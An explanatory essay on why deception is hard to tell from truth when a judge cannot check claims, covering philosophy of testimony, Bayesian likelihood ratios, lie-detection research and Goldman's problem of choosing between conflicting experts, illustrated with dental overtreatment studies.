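# Why deception is hard to separate from truth when the judge cannot check claims independently

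## What does it mean that a judge cannot check a claim?

Most of what people know about medicine, law, history or how a gearbox works comes from what others have told them. Often the listener has no independent way to find out whether a statement is true and has to go by the words, the speaker and the circumstances. An honest speaker and a deceiver can then look much the same. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Philosophers now discuss it as part of the theory of testimony (a statement offered to be believed on the speaker's word). Economists model what informed parties will tell uninformed ones, psychologists measure how well people spot liars, and computer scientists study what a judge can learn from two better-informed parties who argue against each other.

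In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, for example, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists for their recommendations. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, he was in his twenties and had a recent X-ray and a superficial cavity in one tooth, for which Swiss guidelines recommend brushing and another check in a year. Yet 28% of the recommendations were for treatment he did not need. If a patient with that tooth picked two of those dentists at random, their advice would conflict about 40% of the time.

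Suppose one dentist tells a patient that his tooth needs a filling, and another disagrees. The patient is the judge, the person who must decide whether a claim is true or which of two answers is right. The dentists are the speakers, who make claims to him and may argue for them. His verification cost is the time, skill or money he would need to find out whether the tooth needs a filling without relying on either dentist.

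### Three obstacles to checking

The patient may not understand the claim. If a dentist tells him about an approximal lesion confined to the enamel, he may not know what the dentist wants him to believe. A plain explanation solves this problem, but a speaker who doesn't want to be understood can keep using jargon.

He may also understand the claim but have no way to assess it. "This will reach the nerve in two years if we leave it" contains no hard words, but nothing he has seen or learned helps him judge whether it is true. Goldman makes the same distinction among what he calls esoteric statements, those that belong to an expert's field. The novice can't understand some of them because of their vocabulary, and others he understands but still can't evaluate. This can happen with nontechnical subjects too. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other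 about a crime. The juror understands both accounts, but he didn't see the crime and so can't check them himself.

The judge could check some other claims, but only with more time, money or effort than he is willing to spend. The patient could consult five more dentists, study dentistry, or leave the tooth alone for a year and see what happens. Waiting would do little harm if the cautious dentist is right but could do a lot if the other one is, and the patient doesn't know which is right. Goldman assumes that limits of time, cost or ability stop novices from becoming experts before they have to decide, and in ordinary life "cannot check" probably means this more often than it means strict impossibility. Whether a judge can check a claim in this sense depends partly on the stakes. Someone who would not pay for a third opinion about a filling might well pay for one about losing a kidney.

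The truth often doesn't come out afterwards, so the judge doesn't learn whom to believe next time. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe markets for "credence goods", in which an expert seller knows what the customer needs and the customer often cannot verify, even after consuming the service, what he received and paid for. For example, a patient whose tooth gives no trouble after a filling cannot tell whether he needed it, because he would see the same result either way.

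### Deception, error and bluffing

Deception here means an attempt to make a judge believe something the speaker thinks is false. This is slightly wider than the usual philosophical definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats "deceive" as a success verb, so nobody has deceived anyone until a false belief results. We include attempts because a judge has to deal with them before anyone knows whether they will work.

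An honest error is not deception. A dentist who misreads a shadow on an X-ray and sincerely recommends an unnecessary filling has said something false but deceived nobody, though the harm to the patient is the same as if he had lied. A speaker can also say something true while trying to deceive. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the encyclopedia uses as an example, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. The speaker's honesty is therefore a separate question from the truth of the claim. The judge mostly wants to know whether the claim is true, and the speaker's honesty is useful as evidence.

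Deception does not require a false statement either. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Such a truthful but misleading answer is called a palter. John could confirm every word with Valentino's doctor and end up more deceived than before, because checking a statement does not check the conclusion the speaker wants the listener to draw from it.

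Bluffing is harder to classify. Suppose Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Some philosophers call this deception, because Michael made her believe something false that he did not himself believe to be true. On the narrower definition he is not a deceiver, because he did not think the claim was false. It seems best to treat him separately, as a speaker who talks without regard to truth, because he poses a slightly different problem from the liar. A liar's words depend on what he believes, so a judge who knew that he always said the opposite of what he thought could learn a good deal from him. The judge could learn nothing about the bridge from Michael, because his words don't depend on anything that bears on whether it is safe.

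The 28% figure alone cannot support the claim in The Journalist's Resource that a significant number of the Swiss dentists abuse their patients' reliance on them. It combines dentists who saw something that wasn't there, dentists who sincerely favour treating small cavities more aggressively, and dentists who wanted the work. Other results do suggest a financial motive. In a 2017 draft of the study, Gottschalk and colleagues reported more overtreatment where the dentist had spare capacity, measured by the wait for the next appointment. In the published version, *Health Services as Credence Goods*, they also found fewer overtreatment recommendations in standard visits when the patient appeared to have a higher socio-economic status. Even so, a dentist with an empty afternoon might look harder at an X-ray and honestly find more. The data are consistent with deception in some of these surgeries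 but do not identify it in any one of them, and a patient has much less information than the researchers had.

He also cannot infer deceit from a disagreement between two professionals. Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients* describes a study, led by James Naessens, of 286 patients whose primary-care providers had referred them to the clinic. The final diagnosis differed completely from the first in 21% of cases, refined it in 66% and confirmed it in 12%. Because all the patients had been referred, the rates are weak evidence about routine visits, and the study treats the later diagnosis as the correct one. Still, it shows how much professionals can disagree when nobody has an obvious motive to mislead.

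### Taking someone's word and following an argument

A judge can come to believe a claim in two ways. He can take the speaker's word for it, in which case his belief depends on what he thinks of the speaker (philosophers dispute how much evidence of the speaker's reliability he needs first). Or the speaker can give him an argument, and he can accept the conclusion because he sees for himself that the premises are true and support it. In the second case, the speaker's character should not matter.

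An argument can get around this problem, but only to the extent that the judge can assess its premises and how well they support the conclusion. Suppose a dentist says that a tooth needs filling because the X-ray shows a dark patch, a patch of that shape means decay below the surface, and such decay spreads. The patient can see the patch, but he has to take the other two premises on trust, and he is no better placed to judge how strongly they support drilling now rather than looking again in a year. For him, most of the argument is still testimony. Goldman argues more generally that novices commonly can assess neither an expert's specialist premises nor the support they lend to the conclusion. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) likewise distinguishes assessing the issue from assessing the people who testify about it, and calls the first approach extremely unpromising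 for a novice whose experts conflict.

A judge who cannot check a claim but is convinced by an argument for it still learns that the speaker could produce an argument that convinces him. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how easily the speaker could have done the same for a false one.

### How far a message should move a judge

Bayes' theorem makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the update after hearing a message is a single multiplication:

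odds after = odds before × P(message | claim true) / P(message | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio: how probable the message is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a medical test it is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives. If the ratio is above 1, the message should raise the judge's confidence. Below 1 it should lower it, and at exactly 1 the message is irrelevant, however eloquent it was. A rational judge moves only as far as the ratio departs from 1. (Michael's assurance about the bridge has a ratio of 1, since he would have given it either way.)

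The numbers in this example are invented. The judge starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true, so his odds are 1. The message is an argument that he finds convincing. Suppose such an argument exists for 95% of true claims, and a speaker with a true claim finds it.

Suppose first that the speakers who make false claims are honestly mistaken, and that 20% of their false claims come with good-looking arguments. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so a good-looking argument raises the judge's odds from 1 to 4.75 and his belief from 50% to about 83%.

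If a skilled deceiver instead argues for the false claims and can build a convincing argument for 90% of them, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The same argument should then raise the judge's belief only to about 51%. The judge may hear identical words in both cases, but in the second he would be more likely to hear an equally good argument if the claim were false.

In practice the judge seldom knows which case he is in. Mixing the two kinds of speaker gives values in between:

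| Who stands behind the false claims | Convincing argument if true | Convincing argument if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only honest error | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| Deceivers behind one in ten | 95% | 27% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Deceivers behind half | 95% | 55% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Only skilled deceivers | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

A few deceivers do limited damage to a judge who allows for them. The damage is worse when a judge faces deceivers but assumes that any wrong arguments are honest mistakes. He is 83% confident in the arguments that convince him, but only 51% of them are right.

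Hearing more arguments from the same source helps the judge little. Two independent arguments at the honest-error rate would raise his belief from 50% to about 96%, but ten at the deceiver's rate would raise it to only about 63%. Even that figure is too high in most cases, because ten arguments from one speaker are rarely independent. Better arguments for true claims also help little. If every true claim had a convincing argument, the ratio against the skilled deceiver would rise from 1.06 to 1.11, and the judge's belief after one argument would rise to 53%. The share of true claims with convincing arguments cannot exceed 100%, so nearly all the room for improvement is in reducing how often false claims get them.

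How often false arguments succeed depends on what the particular judge finds convincing, as well as on the deceiver. A dentist hearing the same pitch about the same tooth would accept fewer false arguments. Making even one premise easier to check also reduces how many succeed.

The bottom row of the table is close to what game theorists call pooling, where honest and deceptive speakers send the same messages equally often, so the judge learns nothing from them. If the deceiver's 90% rose to 95%, pooling would be complete and the judge would stay at 50% whatever he heard. The opposite is separation, where honest and deceptive speakers behave differently enough for the judge to learn which is which, and it comes in degrees. If the deceiver could find a convincing argument for only 5% of false claims, the likelihood ratio would be 19, and hearing one would move the judge from 50% to 95%.

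Bayes' rule takes the two probabilities as given, so it doesn't determine which of these conditions a judge will meet. A capable deceiver has a strong incentive to raise the second probability towards the first. Checking the claim protects the judge, because a false argument fails when he checks it. If he can't check, something else has to keep the two probabilities apart.

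## May a listener believe what others say, and can liars be spotted?

A judge who can't check a claim could still rely on it if he had good grounds for thinking the speaker honest. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether he needs such grounds before he believes what he hears. Reductionists think he does, and that the grounds must ultimately come from his own perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists think he may believe a speaker unless he has a reason not to. Both views are harder to apply to a speaker who may be a skilled deceiver than to ordinary conversation, where most people have no reason to lie.

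### Hume and the evidence of experience

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume starts from the premise that we can learn that two kinds of things go together only by observing them together. This applies to reports and the events they describe, so our confidence in reports must come from having found that they usually match the facts. Experience has also taught us that people have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Hume thinks that without this experience we would have no confidence in testimony at all.

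Hume thought a judge should grow suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, stand to gain from what they say, or speak either hesitantly or too vehemently. But a deceiver who knows these signs can avoid some of them by speaking fluently, not protesting too much and, if possible, hiding what he stands to gain.

It is also unclear how anyone could collect enough experience to justify believing others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attributes two objections to C. A. J. Coady. First, to find out whether Alice tells the truth, I may have to ask Bill, and to find out about Bill I may have to ask Carly, so my checking is either circular or endless. Second, hardly anyone has time to confirm more than a few of the things they have heard about history, medicine or biology. Goldman is less pessimistic. A small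 child mostly hears people talk about things in front of them both, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker sees them too. That may be good evidence that people usually talk about what they know.

Even if Goldman is right, this evidence comes from claims the child could check. To apply it to a claim about a lesion in tooth enamel, a judge has to assume that speakers are about as truthful when he can't check their claims as when he can. A deceiver can deliberately make that assumption false. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) describes how the craftiest liars might tell the truth about trivial matters to build a reputation for honesty, and lie when the reward is largest.

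Hume describes a fraud that succeeded because the audience couldn't check it. Alexander, a false prophet whom Lucian wrote about, began his career in Paphlagonia, where Hume thinks people were ignorant enough to believe anything. People further away heard exaggerated stories and had no way to get better information. Eventually the emperor Marcus Aurelius trusted Alexander's prophecies about a military expedition. Hume thinks that if Alexander had settled in Athens, the philosophers there would have exposed him and the whole empire would have heard about it. So this protection depends on someone else checking the claims, and on the judge hearing from that person.

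### A default right to believe

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, thought that people are born disposed to believe what others tell them. The class notes *T. Reid's argument* quote his reply to Hume that if credulity came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they do. Reid thought it shrinks instead, since children believe everything until they meet with deceit. This argument is about where trust comes from, and an inborn disposition could still lead us astray, so Reid also needs the claim that we have the same sort of reason to rely on testimony as on our senses. He adds that nature, or God, has inclined us to tell the truth and given us some sense of whom not to trust.

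Coady reaches a similar position by arguing that the reduction fails. People plainly learn from testimony without the evidence Hume requires, he argues, so they must not need it. He concludes that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, like perception.

The best-known statement of a listener's default right to believe what others say is Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle of 1993. As Goldman quotes it, a person is "entitled to accept as true something that is presented as true", provided he understands it, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Burge argues, roughly, that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth, so he does not rely on any observation that people are usually honest. The step from rationality to truth is the weak one when the speaker may be lying, because a deceiver can be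 entirely rational and intelligible.

Burge holds that a listener may believe what he is told unless he has stronger reasons not to. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He may well be entitled to believe the descriptions, but not after he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A skilled deceiver tries to keep the judge from discovering any such reason for doubt. A patient who believes a dentist who deceives him this way has done nothing wrong by Burge's standard, but he still gets a filling he didn't need.

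Critics think the default right to believe what others say is too generous even when nobody is trying to deceive. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees a group of aliens drop a notebook. It contains a report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report but also none to believe it, since he doesn't know whether aliens tell the truth or even whether they use English words as we do. Believing it seems irrational. An anti-reductionist could reply that the strangeness of the case is a reason for doubt, but then it becomes less clear how much his view differs from his opponents'.

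### Watching the speaker

Elizabeth Fricker defends a narrower form of reductionism than Hume's. She thinks it makes little sense to ask whether testimony in general is reliable, because people are much better informed about some subjects, such as their own taste in music, than about others. In her view, the judge should ask whether this speaker is trustworthy about this matter on this occasion, and has to monitor the speaker throughout the conversation for signs of insincerity or ignorance. She exempts young children, who lack the experience to do this.

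Critics of reductionism reply that adults also often lack evidence that a speaker is reliable. If a tourist asks a stranger for directions and hears that his hotel is three blocks away, he seems justified in believing it, although he knows almost nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon answers for the reductionists that the tourist also has information about the situation, and may know, for example, that few people gain anything by sending tourists the wrong way. This answer gives a dental patient less reason to believe that he needs a filling, because the dentist gains from doing it.

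In Lackey's own view, a judge's belief is justified only if he has some positive reason to rely on the speaker and the speaker is in fact reliable. The reason need only be strong enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. If the speaker turns out to be a deceiver, the judge's belief was unjustified even if he had such a reason. This plausibly explains what went wrong, but it doesn't help the judge while he is deciding, because his justification depends partly on the speaker's reliability, which he can't observe.

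In *Knowledge on Trust* (2011), Paul Faulkner argues that a judge wants the truth, while a speaker usually wants to be believed and can want this even when his claim is false. The speaker's word is therefore not much of a reason to believe him, and the judge needs some further reason to think he is being truthful. Faulkner's answer is partly that trust can supply one, because a decent person who sees that someone is depending on him has a reason not to let them down. This may explain much of the honesty between friends and colleagues, but a skilled deceiver can exploit the same dependence.

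Faulkner's problem makes Fricker's monitoring look more attractive. A judge who can't assume that a speaker's interests favour honesty will want to detect whether that speaker is lying. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people can do this.

### How well people spot lies

Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, one from each of 16 strangers. The statements lasted a little under a minute, and usually half were lies. The judges had no training or equipment and had to decide on the spot.

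On average, judges were right 53.98% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The results vary surprisingly little, with fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaging above 60% and the best group reaching 73%. Bond and DePaulo think the occasional high score is mostly chance, because the extreme results come from studies with few judgments.

People recognize truths more accurately than lies, mainly because they tend to believe what they hear. In the 207 groups where Bond and DePaulo could measure accuracy separately for truths and lies, judges correctly classified 61.34% of the truths and 47.55% of the lies, which means they believed about 52% of the lies.

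The likelihood ratio for a statement that seems truthful is therefore about 0.61/0.53, or 1.17 with the unrounded figures. A judge who starts at 50% should move to 53.9%. This is close to what Bond and DePaulo found by counting directly. When half the statements were lies, 54.12% of the statements that judges believed were in fact true. By comparison, the skilled deceiver in the first section's invented example left the judge at 51%.

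Bond and DePaulo point out that people's ability to detect lies looks better when measured in standard deviations. Judges rate truths as more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger difference than most effects in social psychology. This shows that people do detect some difference between the two. But the likelihood ratio matters more to a patient deciding whether to believe his dentist.

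Several things that one might expect to help don't help much:

- Seeing the speaker adds little. Judges who had only video, without sound, scored about 50.5%, while those who read a transcript did about as well as those who could both see and hear the speaker.
- In 20 direct comparisons, police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and other people whose work exposes them to lies did no better than everyone else. Across the wider set of studies they were somewhat more suspicious.
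- Judges who took part in the conversation did no better than onlookers. They were more inclined to believe the speaker.

Researchers disagree about whether a few people have a special talent for spotting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman found a minority of psychotherapists who quickly recognise lies about feelings, and perceptive police officers who recognise lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree. They used a statistical method to estimate how people would score on an infinitely long test, which removes the effect of lucky streaks on short tests. In later work, they concluded that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies.

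These findings matter outside philosophy because American courts generally exclude polygraphs and leave jurors to judge whether a witness is lying. Under one set of model instructions that Bond and DePaulo cite, jurors should consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". Their results suggest a further problem with this advice. Speakers who were strongly motivated to be believed looked more dishonest, and this seems to have been true whether or not they were lying. An innocent defendant has a very strong motive to be believed, and so may look more dishonest even when telling the truth.

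### Wrong cues or weak cues?

One explanation for these results is that people look for the wrong cues. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. In a survey of 58 countries, this was the most common belief about lying in 51. The belief appears to be false. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues and found that neither averting one's gaze nor fidgeting indicates lying. If this explanation is right, people could become good lie detectors by learning better cues.

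The same results also suggest a different explanation, that liars behave much like people telling the truth. Most of the cues DePaulo and colleagues found were faint. Liars had slightly larger pupils and higher voices. They spoke for less time and gave fewer details, and their stories were somewhat less plausible.

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared the cues people say they use to spot liars with the cues that correlate with their verdicts. People say in surveys that they look for eye contact, but it had little relation to their verdicts. They were much more likely to call someone a liar if he seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or if his story was implausible. Hartwig and Bond also compared each of 57 cues' relation to real lying with its relation to the judges' verdicts. The two relations largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.59. Judges generally read the cues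 in the right direction but relied on them too much, since on average the cues were almost three times as strongly related to their verdicts as to actual lies.

To divide up the blame, Hartwig and Bond used a model by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which treats accuracy as the product of three correlations. The first measures how well a speaker's behaviour predicts whether he is lying. The second measures how well the same behaviour predicts the judge's verdict, which will be low if he applies his cues inconsistently. The third measures how closely the judge's use of the cues matches the best use of them. The result was:

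accuracy = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93 = 0.21

The first number, which measures how well behaviour predicts lying, is the smallest. If judges used the cues perfectly, raising the third number to 1, their accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they were also perfectly consistent, it would reach 0.36. But if behaviour predicted lying as well as cues predict what people judge in other fields, where the average correlation is 0.80, accuracy would reach about 0.47 even with judges' present faults.

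The 0.93 deserves some caution because Hartwig and Bond didn't measure it. They divided the accuracy of 0.21, taken from earlier research, by the other two numbers, so the equation was bound to balance. They also had to assume that whatever the coded cues miss about lying is unrelated to whatever they miss about the verdicts. When they replace that assumption with values from other fields, they estimate that the true figure could lie between 0.73 and 0.86. That makes the wrong-cue explanation slightly stronger, but even at 0.73, perfect use of the cues would raise accuracy only to about 0.27.

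Weak cues seem to be the main problem, and teaching people what to look for would probably achieve little. The same limit applies to machines to some extent. The 0.36 comes from statistical formulas fitted to the speakers' behaviour, so a computer would have trouble beating it unless it found signals the researchers hadn't recorded.

All of these figures describe ordinary speakers, mostly students whom an experimenter asked to lie. Some of them presumably dislike lying and do it badly. A practised deceiver has chosen to lie and has had time to prepare, and Bond and DePaulo found that prepared lies are harder to detect. But in experiments that varied the speakers' motivation, lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when the speakers badly wanted to succeed, though comparisons between studies didn't show this. A likelihood ratio of 1.15 is probably too high for a professional fraudster,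 but the evidence doesn't establish by how much.

### When most speakers are honest

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory offers an explanation of how people get by despite being so bad at spotting lies. In ordinary conversation, people believe a speaker without weighing up whether he is honest. They consider deception only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive or a contradiction with what they already know. This works well because most speakers are honest most of the time, but it means that people will believe the occasional liar.

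Levine's theory makes the share of lies in the experiments important. Half of the statements are usually lies, which is probably far more than in everyday life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of truth-default theory with this 50–50 split as one of its themes. The effect is easy to calculate if we assume that judges keep believing 61.34% of truths and 52.45% of lies whatever the setting:

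| Share of statements that are true | Chance that a statement is true if it seems truthful | Chance that it is true if it seems a lie | Share the typical judge gets right | Share he would get right by believing everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 8% | 49% | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 45% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 91% | 88% | 60% | 90% |

In the bottom row, a judge who tries to sort truths from lies is right 60% of the time, while one who believes everything is right 90% of the time. Even a statement that strikes him as a lie is 88% likely to be true, so he ought to believe it anyway. His impression of the speaker is too weak to outweigh the fact that nearly everyone in this setting is honest. (Real judges adjust to some extent. In a setting like this they would be less suspicious than in a laboratory, and so would lose less by trying.)

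The top row shows why this should not become a rule. If nine in ten of the people who make a certain kind of claim are lying, a truthful manner raises the chance that the claim is true only from 10% to 12%. The relevant share of liars is also the share among people who would say this particular thing to this judge, rather than in conversation generally, and deceivers have some control over it. Bond and DePaulo note that liars who can choose where to lie should pick settings in which people are trusting. A man may be right to believe everything his neighbours tell him and still be badly wrong to believe strangers who phone about his savings.

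### Does this refute Fricker?

Joseph Shieber and Kourken Michaelian use the psychological findings to argue against the monitoring requirement. If a judge is justified in believing a speaker only when monitoring has given him good reason to trust that speaker, and it hardly ever does, then people are hardly ever justified in believing what they hear. That conclusion seems absurd, so they reject the requirement. Michaelian holds that testimony is a good source of belief mainly because most speakers are honest, and that the judge's vigilance contributes little.

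The table supports them on one point. In an honest setting, the judge's confidence comes almost entirely from the setting rather than from watching the speaker. Fricker could accept this and still say that the judge needs evidence about the setting. That would weaken the demand to monitor each speaker's manner, but it would be a fairly easy concession, and Kenyon's answer about the tourist already comes close to making it.

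Dan Sperber, a cognitive scientist, replied to Michaelian in 2013 that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant. If nobody doubted or punished lies, the high share of honest statements would fall. Bond and DePaulo similarly describe how people who discover a deception shun the liar and warn others about him. This seems right, but it depends on people eventually finding out. Vigilance of this kind deters lying much less when the truth doesn't come out afterwards, as with a dental filling that gives no trouble.

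The experiments also tested a rather narrow kind of monitoring. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judge already knew the speaker, had been trained or could use a systematic method to analyse what the speaker said. Defenders of Fricker can say that a sensible judge does more than watch a stranger for a minute. He draws on what he knows about the person, asks questions and looks for details he can check.

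Judges detect lies slightly better when they have seen the speaker beforehand. In experiments that allowed this, accuracy rose from 52.26% to 55.91%. Bond and DePaulo report that long-term acquaintances also score within a few points of 50%, even though they know each other's habits far better. People are reluctant to think that someone they know is lying, which may cancel out what they have learned about that person.

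Outside the laboratory, people seem to discover lies differently. Bond and DePaulo recount that when Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked people how they had found out about a lie, respondents rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved at the time. The discovery had usually taken days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people. The experiments exclude all of this, and information about what the speaker stands to gain. They therefore show that judges learn little from a speaker's manner, but not how much judges could learn by other means.

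Questioning has more promise when it makes liars and honest people behave more differently, which Hartwig and Bond conclude is the best way to improve lie detection. Suppose a police officer has footage of a suspect outside a shop on the evening of a burglary. If he reveals it at once, a guilty suspect can make up an innocent reason for being there. If he first asks the suspect to describe his evening, an innocent man has little reason to leave out the shop, while a guilty man may well say he was nowhere near it. The officer can then compare the answer with the footage instead of trying to read the suspect's face.

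Asking for checkable detail can similarly expose a liar, but not if he knows that nobody can check his answers. A man who says he spent the evening at the cinema can describe the mood of the film whether or not he went. If someone asks where he sat and whom he spoke to, a liar must either be vague or risk being caught. But a dentist who falsely claims to see decay on an X-ray can point to an exact spot and explain how deep it goes without any risk, unless the patient can show the picture to someone else who can read it.

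## Can a novice tell which of two experts to trust?

A patient whose two dentists disagree about an X-ray has to choose between them, though both claim to understand it and he can't read it himself. Socrates raises an early version of this problem in the *Charmides* when he asks how to tell a real doctor from a pretended one.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that laypeople who rely on experts must do so blindly. Goldman takes this to imply that a layperson can gain knowledge from an expert but can't be rationally justified in trusting her. The layperson can't assess her argument, and he doesn't know most of the objections to it or the answers to them. If Hardwig is right, a patient who trusts an honest dentist rather than a deceiver is just lucky.

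Goldman accepts that the patient lacks the dentist's reasons for her diagnosis, but thinks he may still have grounds to believe that her reasons are better than her rival's. A default right to believe what people say doesn't help him choose between the dentists, because it applies equally to both and they can't both be right. In Goldman's example, a juror faced with two conflicting eyewitnesses can ask whether each was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can make similar checks on experts.

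Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that whether someone is an expert and whether she sincerely believes what she says are separate questions. Evidence of expertise therefore supports a claim only if the expert is honest. A dentist who lies about a tooth may know more about teeth than his honest rival, and he can use that knowledge to choose lies that patients won't discover.

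Goldman suggests five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A deceiver can fake all of these to some extent, though some are much harder to fake.

### Judging an argument without understanding it

If a patient can see for himself that a dentist's argument is good, he has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. A novice may be able to assess an argument's exoteric premises, which lie outside the expert's field. The patient knows whether cold drinks hurt, for example. But most expert arguments also need esoteric premises, so Goldman thinks novices will rarely have this kind of justification.

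Goldman suggests that a novice can learn something from how experts argue. Suppose a patient hears two dentists disagree. The first has an apparent rebuttal for every piece of evidence the second offers, while she never answers his evidence. The patient can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but a plausible explanation for the pattern is that the first dentist knows more about the subject, which would make him more likely to be right. Goldman calls this pattern dialectical superiority, and he calls the support it gives for believing the first dentist indirect argumentative justification.

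A deceiver can interfere with both steps of this inference. Guerrero notes that a coach could train an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even when the expert has no real answer. Since the novice can't assess the content of the replies, there is almost no limit to how well coaching can work. And if the dentist who knows more is lying, his knowledge doesn't make his claim more likely to be true.

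Goldman considers quick, smooth answers much weaker evidence than a pattern of unanswered rebuttals, because well-coached witnesses can also be quick and smooth. He therefore doesn't think novices should simply trust the better debater. But a novice can often tell only that the expert replied, so it is hard to see how the novice could reliably distinguish a rebuttal from a confident evasion.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. More likely, the better arguer is sometimes the real expert and sometimes not, and the novice doesn't know how often. If the debaters always outshone the experts, a novice could do well by trusting whoever argued worse, at least until deceivers learned to argue badly on purpose.

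Courts often face this problem, because each side can look for experts who will support it. *Trials & tribulations* quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 remark that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount". The legal scholar Scott Brewer argues that demeanour is an especially bad guide in adversarial trials, where people pay well for it. He thinks that judges and juries choose arbitrarily when they rely on demeanour, reputation and credentials to decide between scientific experts, and that verdicts which depend on such choices are often legally unjustified.

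Ribeiro argues in *No Need to Toss a Coin* that we should stop looking for a criterion that works in every case, because what makes testimony reliable depends on the kind of testimony. This seems a fair answer to the claim that novices can never choose well, but it is less useful to a juror, who still has to decide which signs to rely on in a particular trial.

### Counting the experts

Goldman argues that the value of a majority depends on how its members came to agree, so asking more dentists and going with the majority may not help the patient. A rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it. Similarly, if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand of them is no more evidence than his opinion alone.

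Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to make this precise. When two experts, X and Y, both endorse a claim, the likelihood ratio for their combined testimony is the product of two fractions:

[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)]

The first fraction gives the value of X's opinion on its own. The second gives what Y's agreement adds, which depends on whether Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y is equally likely to agree in both cases, the second fraction is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. This can happen even if Y often disagrees with X.

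To see how much this matters, suppose (with invented numbers) that X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A patient who starts at 50% should move to 80% after hearing X. What he should believe after learning that Y agrees depends on how Y forms his opinion:

| How Y forms his opinion | Chance he agrees with X if the claim is true | Chance he agrees with X if it is false | What Y adds (ratio) | Belief after both |
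| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always repeats X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Sometimes repeats X, regardless of the truth | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Checks some of X's reasoning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Examines the tooth independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

A majority can be wrong even when every member is as reliable as the people who disagree. Suppose ten dentists recommend a filling, but nine of them are repeating the tenth, while two others have examined the tooth independently and advise against it. Assume that the tenth dentist and the two dissenters are each right 80% of the time, and that the tooth was as likely as not to need a filling before anyone gave an opinion. The odds in favour of a filling are then 4 × ¼ × ¼, or ¼, which means the tooth has a 20% chance of needing one.

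The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise, and so may count how many agree. Goldman replies that people in the same field very often share influences, and that a novice can know this. He thinks the novice needs some reason to believe that one expert could have caught another's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment, or by thinking of objections the other had missed and finding answers to them.

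David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady) objects in *When experts disagree* (2006) that dependent opinions can have value. He thinks that Goldman's examples are unconvincing and his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

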